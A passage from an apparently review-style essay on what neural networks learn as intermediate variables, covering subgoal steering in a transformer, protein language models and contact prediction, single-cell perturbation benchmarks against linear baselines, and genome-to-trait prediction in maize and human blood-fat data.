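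The researchers first trained a transformer on sequences of moves by expert agents that had each completed three subgoals. The model had to predict the agent's next move and, as a side task, what the agent would observe next. The data contained no rewards or descriptions of what the agent was trying to reach.

The expected variable here is the current subgoal. It is much easier to learn from moves than from a final reward, because an agent heading for the blue cell is more likely to step towards it. Each move gives some evidence about the subgoal, which in turn helps predict the other moves. Linear probes could read the subgoal from the model's activations, and their predictions became more confident as the agent's moves made its destination clearer.

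To find out whether the subgoals could also control the model's behaviour, Kobayashi and colleagues fitted one small edit U for each subgoal and applied it to the activations e at one layer:

e ← e + Ue.

The model's own weights stayed fixed. It had a high success rate on longer tasks when the right edits were switched on in the right order. The edits worked best near the middle of the network, whereas the probes could detect the subgoals through the last layer. This is consistent with the model computing a subgoal first and then using the remaining layers to convert it into a move. But the researchers trained the edits on labelled subgoals, so some of the skill may have come from that training.

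The hard task in the grid world was to complete six subgoals in a row, with a reward only at the end. None of the transitions between consecutive subgoals had appeared in the original training data. Fine-tuning the pre-trained model with ordinary reinforcement learning failed, because random variation in single moves produced a complete solution only about once in a million attempts, too rarely to learn from. A learned representation of subgoals was therefore not enough to make the task learnable.

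Kobayashi and colleagues added a second network, a metacontroller, which produces edits for the frozen model. They trained it to improve the prediction of expert moves, without subgoal labels, while limiting how much information it could pass on. During this training it had access to the whole sequence, including later moves. At each step, the code z that determines the edit follows

z_now = β × z_new + (1 − β) × z_before,

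where z_new is a fresh proposal and β lies between 0 and 1. When β is close to 0, the previous edit stays in place. After training, β was near 0 most of the time and rose to about 1 when the agent changed subgoals, although nothing in the loss referred to such changes.

Reinforcement learning could then choose between edits instead of single moves. A learner that picks one of four subgoals at random six times, and carries out each one perfectly, completes the hard task once in 4,096 attempts, which is often enough to learn from. With this method, the model reached a high success rate on both the grid and the robot task, while the other methods compared failed to learn within a million attempts.

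Two of the failed methods show what the successful one needed. When the metacontroller had to choose a new edit at every step, the model started with a fairly high success rate but did not improve, presumably because a single reward was divided among too many choices. When the researchers trained the metacontroller and the main model together from the start, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the beginning of the sequence, and the later reinforcement learning failed. Subgoals that matched the task appeared only when the main model first learned to predict actions by itself and then stayed fixed.

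The method also depends on the experts. They were already pursuing the subgoals, so their moves contained evidence about them, although nobody had labelled it. Kobayashi and colleagues thought that reinforcement learning from scratch, without expert sequences, had practically no chance of succeeding on these tasks.

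## Biology: from protein sequences to contacts, cells and traits

When gradient descent fails to learn parity, the fault lies in how the network learns, not in the training examples. On real data, a model can also fail because it has too few examples, or because the input doesn't determine the outcome. If f is the model and f* is the best possible prediction from the input x, the average squared error splits into two parts:

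average of (y − f(x))² = average of (y − f*(x))² + average of (f*(x) − f(x))².

The first part comes from information that the input lacks, so neither more examples nor better training can reduce it. The second part is the model's own shortfall. To find out whether it comes from the examples or the training, researchers can give a different learner the same examples. If that learner does much better, the examples did not limit the first model.

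Biologists have trained networks on three tasks, ordered by how far the prediction is from the input: filling in missing letters in a protein sequence, predicting how a cell responds when researchers alter one of its genes, and predicting a trait such as flowering time from a genome.

### Contacts from protein sequences

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues. Biologists write each of the 20 types as a letter. The chain folds, so residues far apart in the sequence can end up touching. A contact map lists which pairs touch, and is largely enough to work out the protein's shape.

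Rives, Meier and colleagues (2021), in *Biological structure and function emerge from scaling unsupervised learning*, trained transformers on up to 250 million protein sequences to predict hidden residues from the rest of each sequence. The training data included no structures, but they expected the models to learn about structure because a protein's shape influences which residues appear in its sequence.

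Suppose two touching residues attract each other because one has a positive charge and the other a negative charge. If a mutation makes the positive one negative, the two repel, and the protein may stop working unless the other becomes positive. The charges at these two positions therefore tend to change together among related proteins in different species, which biologists call coevolution. A model can fill in one of the two residues more accurately by using the other. Each such contact improves prediction by itself, so a model can learn contacts one at a time.

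Biologists were already using coevolution to find contacts. They line up related proteins in a table called an alignment, with one row per protein and one column per position, and look for columns that vary together. Simple correlations are misleading, because if residue 10 touches residue 50 and residue 50 touches residue 90, then 10 and 90 will also vary together. The Potts model separates direct links from indirect ones. It extends the Ising model from two states to 21 (the amino acids and a gap), and gives a sequence x the probability

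P(x) ∝ exp(Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ Jᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)).

Here hᵢ measures how much position i favours each amino acid, and Jᵢⱼ is a table of how much positions i and j favour each combination of amino acids. After fitting the model to an alignment, researchers predict contacts between the pairs of positions with the largest values in J.

Rives and colleagues trained linear probes to find contacts between residues at least 24 positions apart, then tested them on types of fold that were not in the probes' training data. For a protein of length L, 8.4% of the L pairs ranked highest by the probe were real contacts when the transformer was untrained. The share rose to 42.8% with their best trained transformer, compared with 32.6% for a Potts model. Training on a more varied collection, with fewer near-duplicate sequences, raised the score from 22.0% to 35.3% for networks of the same design.

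These probes learned from known structures, so some of the knowledge could have come from the probes rather than the language model. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, avoided this problem with a method that uses no structures. They replaced each residue in turn with every possible amino acid and recorded how the model's predictions changed at all the other positions. Applied to a Potts model, this procedure returns exactly the tables J, so the two kinds of model can be compared directly. They checked the L/2 strongest links between positions in each of 1,431 proteins. On average, 80% of the links from ESM-2, a later model from the same line of research, were real contacts, compared with 67% for a standard linear model of coevolution.

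The same information appears in the network's attention patterns. In *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, Thorstenson (2026) averaged the attention patterns of a few heads, chosen using as few as ten proteins with known contacts. This matched or outperformed Zhang and colleagues' method on every model tested that reads sequences in both directions, except the smallest. Both methods failed on two models that read only from left to right, so training a model to use the residues on both sides may matter for this type of representation.

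### Statistics of evolution or physics of folding

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models predict contacts because they have learned the physics that makes a chain fold. They used 18 isoforms, variants of a protein that can lack part of the usual sequence. One isoform of human myoglobin lacks two of the protein's helices. Without them, oily residues that are normally buried would be exposed to water, so the rest of the chain is unlikely to keep its shape. Yet ESMFold, which predicts structures from ESM-2's activations, gave the remaining part almost the same shape as in the full protein. AlphaFold2, which uses alignments, made the same mistake.

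Zhang and colleagues conclude from another experiment that ESM-2 instead recognises pairs of short sequence patterns, or motifs, and looks up how they usually interact. They hid all of a protein except two short segments that touch, then gradually revealed more residues. Revealing the segments' neighbours restored the predicted contact about three times as effectively as revealing residues at random. The predicted contact often appeared suddenly. In one protein, ESM-2 did not predict it with 13 neighbouring residues revealed on each side, but predicted it fully with 14.

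ESM-2 is also less accurate for proteins with few relatives in its training data. This gap comes from limited data, so more sequences from rare families would probably narrow it. The isoform error has a different cause. To fill in residues in natural proteins, a model must learn which combinations have survived evolution, but it can do this without learning why a chain folds, much as the orbit models could forecast using an ellipse instead of a force.

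### Renaming the amino acids

Researchers often cite accurate contact maps as evidence that protein models compute coevolution the way a Potts model does. Batra and Keluskar (2026) tested this claim in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling* by renaming the amino acids. They chose a random new letter for each of the 20 types and applied the same changes to every sequence in a family, so that every alanine might become tryptophan, for example.

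A Potts model has to give the same contacts after the renaming. If π(a) is the new name for amino acid a, define a new set of tables by

J′ᵢⱼ(π(a), π(b)) = Jᵢⱼ(a, b),

and rename h in the same way. The new model gives each renamed sequence the probability that the old model gave the original, so it fits the renamed alignment equally well. The renaming only rearranges the rows and columns of each table, which doesn't affect the size of its entries, and the contact scores depend only on that size. The proof also requires the fitting procedure to treat all amino acids alike and the gap to keep its own symbol.

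The protein language models gave very different results. The table shows the share of each model's original contacts that it still predicted after the renaming. In the last column, the researchers renamed amino acids only within groups of chemically similar ones, which changed 15 of the 20.

| Model | 2 renamed | 6 renamed | 10 renamed | All 20 renamed | Similar ones only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
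| ESM-2 (650 million weights) | 0.702 | 0.354 | 0.100 | 0.015 | 0.655 |
| MSA Transformer | 0.775 | 0.471 | 0.244 | 0.147 | 0.536 |
| AMPLIFY | 0.559 | 0.222 | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.414 |
| Potts model | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

An overlap of 0.015 is about what random guessing would give. Larger versions of ESM-2 handled swaps between similar amino acids better, but not random renaming. The renaming also reduced ESM-2's accuracy. On the protein ubiquitin, 73.7% of its top predictions were real contacts before and 5.3% after, while the Potts model stayed at 31.6%.

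The number of changed residues doesn't explain the difference between the last two columns. In the protein cytochrome c, renaming within groups changed 76 of the 104 residues, and ESM-2 kept 70% of its contacts. When Batra and Keluskar put random amino acids at the same 76 positions, ESM-2 kept 1.3%.

ESM-2 wasn't trained on such sequences, but Batra and Keluskar conclude that unfamiliarity alone can't explain the collapse. They measured unfamiliarity by how much the renaming lowered the probability that ESM-2 gave to a sequence's residues. Less familiar sequences did tend to lose more contacts, with a correlation of −0.70. But with random renaming, unfamiliarity stopped rising after six amino acids had been renamed, while the overlap fell by more than another factor of ten. With swaps between similar amino acids, unfamiliarity kept rising while the overlap stayed above 0.65.

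This reply shows that chemical similarity matters as well as familiarity, but the comparison with the Potts model is still unfair. The Potts model learns from the renamed alignment, which contains many related sequences. ESM-2 receives a single renamed sequence, and its information about that protein's relatives is stored in its weights, in the original letters. Even if ESM-2 had stored a perfect Potts model for every protein family, it would fail this test, because the new letters would retrieve the wrong parameters. The result therefore rules out that ESM-2 works out coevolution from its input, but a single sequence doesn't contain that information anyway. ESM-2 could still have learned coevolution during training, and the result fits Zhang and colleagues' account of a model that looks up motifs.

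MSA Transformer is a better test because it receives a whole alignment, so its input included the information that the Potts model used. Yet MSA Transformer kept only 15% of its contacts. Its training had never rewarded treating the letters as interchangeable, since each always stood for the same amino acid. Batra and Keluskar accept that a model trained on renamed proteins might pass. There is good reason to expect this, because a new network starts with a random representation for every letter, so which letter stands for which amino acid makes no difference.

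The overlap of 0.655 suggests that ESM-2 has learned an intermediate variable, the chemical class of each residue. To some extent it treats similar amino acids as interchangeable, like the synonyms in the layered artificial data. Rives and colleagues had also found that their model's representations grouped amino acids by chemical properties, such as whether they repel water. But swapping similar amino acids doesn't always preserve the contact map. In a small part of another protein, protein G, such swaps left only 7% of the contacts.

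### Predicting the effect of altering a gene

The next task is to predict how gene activity in a cell changes when researchers silence or boost one gene. Every cell makes RNA copies of its active genes, and counting these copies shows how active each gene is. Because genes regulate one another, altering one changes the activity of many others. One would expect a model that predicts these changes to represent which genes regulate which.

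Single-cell foundation models learn from measurements of millions of cells, most of them not deliberately altered. Their developers hoped the models would learn how genes are regulated in the process. The developers of one such model, Geneformer, wrote that it had "gained a fundamental understanding of network dynamics" (quoted in Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues, 2026, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*).

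*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) and two other deep learning models (GEARS and CPA). The first experiment used data from leukaemia cells in which other researchers had boosted the activity of either one gene or two. The models trained on all 100 single-gene cases and half of the 124 pairs, then predicted the effects of boosting the other 62 pairs.

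One baseline predicted that nothing would change. The other added up the effects of the single alterations,

ŷ = y_A + y_B − y₀,

where y₀ is the activity of every gene in unaltered cells, and y_A and y_B are the activities after boosting gene A or gene B alone. If boosting A raises another gene's activity from 5 to 7, on a logarithmic scale, and boosting B raises it from 5 to 6, the baseline predicts 8 for both together. This baseline doesn't use the data on pairs at all.

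The main measure of error was the distance between predicted and observed activity,

√Σ(ŷ_g − y_g)²,

over the 1,000 most active genes. Every deep learning model had a substantially larger error than the additive baseline. Other measures gave the same overall result, including Pearson delta, which is the correlation between predicted and observed changes from unaltered cells.

Adding the effects of single alterations should miss cases where two alterations interact, and a model that represents regulation might predict these better. In 5,035 of 124,000 possible cases, a gene's activity differed clearly from the sum. None of the models identified these cases better than the baseline that predicted no change. That baseline can find some interactions because its prediction differs from the sum wherever the single effects are large. It is therefore counted as correct when two alterations together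 do less than expected. The models rarely predicted the opposite case, in which two alterations strengthen each other's effects, and when they did, they were usually wrong.

The training data included every single-gene alteration that the additive baseline used, so it contained enough information to match the baseline. The models' failure to match it was therefore a failure of training. One hint of what went wrong is that, for most genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT predicted the same activity whichever genes the researchers had altered.

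### Genes that the model has never seen altered

In a harder experiment, the models had to predict the effect of silencing a gene that was not among the altered genes in the training data. The additive baseline can't do this, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used two others. One always predicted the average of all the training alterations. The other was a linear model,

Y ≈ GWPᵀ + b,

where Y holds the activity of each gene after each alteration, b is the average, each row of G describes a measured gene with ten numbers and each row of P describes an altered gene with ten numbers. The descriptions came from the training data itself. A gene that tends to rise and fall with certain others across the experiments gets a description similar to theirs, so the model assumes that silencing it has similar effects.

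None of the deep learning models consistently did better than either baseline. The researchers also used the descriptions of genes from inside scGPT and scFoundation in the linear model. This combination beat the average and did at least as well as scGPT's own output. So the foundation models contained some useful information about genes, but they were no better than a linear formula at turning it into predictions. Their descriptions also did not consistently beat the ones calculated from the small training set.

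The best predictions came from a linear model that described each altered gene using data from experiments that silenced the same gene in a different type of cell. These data helped more than training on millions of unaltered cells.

Suppose two genes, X and Y, are always active together. X may activate Y, Y may activate X, or a third gene may activate both. Silencing X affects Y only in the first case, but unaltered cells can look the same in all three. More observations of the same kind would not distinguish these cases, so the models lacked relevant information despite having a huge amount of data.

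The benchmark was limited to four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines, and to three days of fine-tuning. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check their code, and the one correction they received, for CPA, made the results worse.

### Later benchmarks

Later benchmarks cover far more data. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on 25 datasets with 24 measures. Predicted and observed gene activity correlated above 0.95 in most datasets, mainly because most genes hardly change. On this measure, alterations with almost no effect looked easiest to predict. When the researchers scored only the changes in activity, the models did better on alterations with large effects, which stand out from the noise.

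They also found that fine-tuning pushed the foundation models' predictions towards the average response, and that scGPT's predictions matched the real variation among cells less well as training continued. This supports the diagnosis of a training failure. Yet another deep model, PerturbNet, was best at identifying which genes respond when one or two genes are altered. No method consistently predicted responses in one cell type from those in another.

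Predicting the average response is a strong baseline because many alterations disturb a cell in similar ways. If most of them cause the same stress reaction, a model that always predicts this reaction will correlate well with the measured responses, even if it has no information about which gene changed. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) therefore treats beating the average as the minimum evidence that a model has learned something specific to each alteration.

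Another benchmark qualifies the success of linear models. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on six datasets, always testing them on genes whose alteration was not in the training data. The best method was a random forest (a collection of decision trees) that used the Gene Ontology, biologists' database of what each gene does. The second best was a random forest that used scFoundation's internal descriptions of genes. This fits the earlier finding that the foundation models' internal descriptions are more useful than their predictions.

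Their paper also shows how easily rankings can change. Many models predict one average cell per alteration, and the evaluation software copies that prediction to match the number of real cells. A statistical test then treats the copies as independent observations. With 100 copies and 100 real control cells, the test statistic becomes about 7.6 times as large as it should be, and tiny predicted changes count as significant. On one common measure, the best method changed in 86.7% of comparisons when the researchers evaluated a long list of genes instead of a short one.

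In *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026), gene descriptions derived from language, another form of human knowledge, best predicted which genes responded in one dataset. On a much larger screen, every model's predictions correlated modestly with the actual changes.

*PerturbDiff* (2026) provides evidence that the amount of data matters. Without pretraining, the model beat all its competitors on nearly all measures on two large datasets, one with about 100 million cells, but came second on a smaller one. The large datasets test drugs or immune signals rather than silenced genes, so size is not the only difference. Still, a deep model can clearly do better than simple methods on some of these tasks.

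In others, a simple method can explain the deep model's success. In *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) predicted how a type of immune cell missing from the training data would react to interferon, a signal that cells release during infections. Predicting the average reaction of the other cell types gave an R² of 0.81 for the genes that responded most. The researchers then scaled that average up or down for each cell type, according to how active certain interferon-related genes were before treatment. This raised the R² to 0.87, which matched scGen, a standard deep model. One number per cell type therefore accounts for much of scGen's advantage over the average reaction. The full method, with a few more corrections, did significantly better than scGen on eight of nine measures across four datasets.

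None of these comparisons shows whether a model represents gene regulation. *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested this more directly for scGPT and Geneformer. Researchers often treat attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. But once a predictor had simple facts about each gene, adding these attention links did not improve its predictions of which genes an alteration affects. The models might still represent regulation in a form that this common method doesn't detect.

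### Sorting the causes

*A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) proposes using the distance between a predicted response and the nearest training response as a warning that the prediction may fail. It combined three foundation models with the same decoder, the part that turns internal activity into a predicted response. With all three, predictions were accurate for the gene RPL6 and poor for the gene SNAPC5. The decoder can combine only a limited set of response patterns, so it does badly when a gene's effects require a different one. Reliability fell smoothly as the distance from the training alterations grew.

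For a gene far from all the training alterations, the natural remedy is to run more varied experiments. For two genes altered separately in the training data, the additive baseline shows that the available experiments were enough for a better prediction, so the remedy is better training. Gene descriptions from databases and texts also help because they contain results of past experiments that measurements of unaltered cells leave out. Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues note that some newer measures are more favourable to foundation models, and they consider the value of these models an open question.

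### From a genome to a trait

A trait such as flowering time or blood fat level is much further from the input. A genetic variant may alter how active a gene is, which changes the amount of a protein, which changes the chemistry of a cell, and so on up to the whole organism. A biologist would expect a model to learn variables that correspond to these molecular steps, but the data usually contain only the genome and the trait.

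Most variants have tiny effects on a complex trait. In a sample of n people, chance alone produces correlations of about 1/√n between a variant and the trait. A variant that explains 0.01% of the differences between people has a true correlation of only 0.01. Geneticists test so many variants at once that they require very strong evidence, and a strict threshold corresponds to a correlation about 5.7 times as large as chance would produce. For this variant, that takes

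n ≈ (5.7 / 0.01)² ≈ 325,000 people.

The number of variants causes a separate problem. A linear model gives each variant a weight, and if there are more variants than people in the training data, infinitely many sets of weights fit that data perfectly. Most of these sets will predict badly for other people. Including interactions between variants makes this worse, because 200,000 variants form about 20 billion pairs.

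More genetic data can't remove the error that the environment adds. Genetically identical plants can flower at different times in Nebraska and Michigan, and a model that receives only the genome has no information about where a plant grows. This error belongs to the first part of the error formula, and the small effects and the excess of variants belong to the second.

Plant breeders still rely on linear models to predict traits, although a flexible network could in principle learn the molecular steps and use them to make the prediction. Kontolati, Gladstone and colleagues (2025) report in *Biology-informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data* that no other type of model consistently beats linear models across crops, populations and traits.

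### Measured intermediates during training

Kontolati and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by using measurements of gene activity, but only during training. A breeder who is choosing among seeds has their genomes and can't yet measure anything else. The researchers used data on 693 lines of maize, with about 20,000 variants for each trait, and built the network in three steps:

1. They used the measured activity of genes to predict flowering time, and kept the roughly 1,000 genes that helped most.
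2. For each of these genes, they found the variants that best predicted its activity, and gave the gene a small subnetwork that received only those variants.
3. They trained another network to combine the outputs of the subnetworks into a prediction of flowering time.

The measurements determined which connections the network had, but they were neither inputs nor training targets. The network therefore had far fewer weights to learn, and each subnetwork had one output that could represent its gene's activity.

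To imitate a shortage of data, the researchers trained on only a fifth of the lines, about 139 plants, and tested on the rest. They measured the rank correlation between the predicted and true order of flowering. The new network did better than the standard linear method in most comparisons, improving the correlation by up to 56%. The gains were clearest within individual subpopulations such as sweet corn or popcorn. Ranking plants within a subpopulation is harder than ranking all the lines together, where a model can predict part of the order from subpopulation alone.

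Both models receive only the genome when they make predictions, so the gain can't come from information about the environment. It shows that the linear method had not extracted all it could from the genomes and flowering times. However, the linear method lacks both the new network's wiring based on gene activity and its ability to represent interactions, so the gene activity measurements may not account for the whole gain.

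In most settings, models that received measured gene activity directly did better than models that used the genome. This advantage is harder to interpret because gene activity partly reflects the conditions in which a plant grew, so it may supply information that the genome lacks. Gene activity is also closer to the trait, so a model needs fewer examples to learn from it.

The subnetworks that most affected the prediction also tended to produce outputs that correlated with the measured activity of their genes, even though the network had not trained on those measurements. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each subnetwork received only variants that the researchers had chosen because they predict its gene's activity, and nearly any combination of those variants would correlate with that activity to some degree.

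The network did worse when the test plants were only distantly related to the training plants. It generalised well when the researchers left one of the main breeding groups out of the training data, but not when they left out sweet corn or tropical maize, in which genes are probably regulated differently. In those cases, the network's fixed wiring was a disadvantage. Kontolati and colleagues also note that measurements of gene activity are noisy and vary with time, place and tissue.

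### A simulation with known intermediates

Nobody knows the best possible prediction for real maize, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining error comes from each cause. Kontolati and colleagues therefore also simulated how plants grow branches. In the simulation, 1,600 genes affect three hormones and the sugar sucrose, and these four substances determine when a bud starts to grow. The researchers gave the network the correct connections between the genes, the four substances and the outcome, but not the equations.

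When the researchers had fewer plants than genes, this network had a much lower error than an ordinary one, by up to 75%. With 20,000 plants, the ordinary network nearly caught up using the same design and training, so its earlier failure was due to too little data. A linear model could not fully catch up with any number of plants, because it can't represent how the substances interact.

Even with the correct wiring, the network did not recover all the expected variables. Its internal value for sucrose closely matched the true amount, but its values for the hormones mostly did not. The prediction depended most on sucrose, so an error in that value would have affected it the most. The researchers then added a term to the loss that penalized differences between the internal values and the true amounts. All four internal values matched better, and the predictions improved when data was scarce.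 Measuring the substances in only 10% of the plants worked almost as well as measuring them in all of them. A similar term did not help with the maize data, where the measurements were noisier.

### A human trait with a built-in hierarchy

Far more data is available for people. In *A genotype-phenotype transformer to assess and explain polygenic risk*, Lee, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used data from 423,888 participants in the UK Biobank, a health study, to predict the ratio of two blood fats, which indicates how well the body responds to insulin. Researchers usually predict such traits with a polygenic score, which adds up the effects of many genetic variants and ignores interactions between them.

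Their network, G2PT, has a layer for genes and further layers for biological systems taken from the Gene Ontology, such as cholesterol transport. It predicted the trait better than all the polygenic scores they tested, although it used only a few thousand variants and some of the scores used hundreds of thousands. Removing both the genes and the systems lowered its accuracy substantially, while removing only the systems, or only the links between them, mostly had a modest effect. As in maize, the structure people supplied helped the model use the genome better, even with hundreds of thousands of examples.

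The design still left some of the intermediate steps to be learned in training. Many variants lie near several genes, so it is often unclear which one they affect. One variant could act through either APOA5, which helps to transport fats, or BUD13, which helps to process RNA. G2PT gave much more attention to APOA5. Attention alone is weak evidence, as Kendiukhov's results on cells suggest, but a separate type of genetic data, which the network never received, also links this trait to APOA5 and not to BUD13. For this variant, training on the trait alone apparently picked out the right gene from the options the researchers had given.
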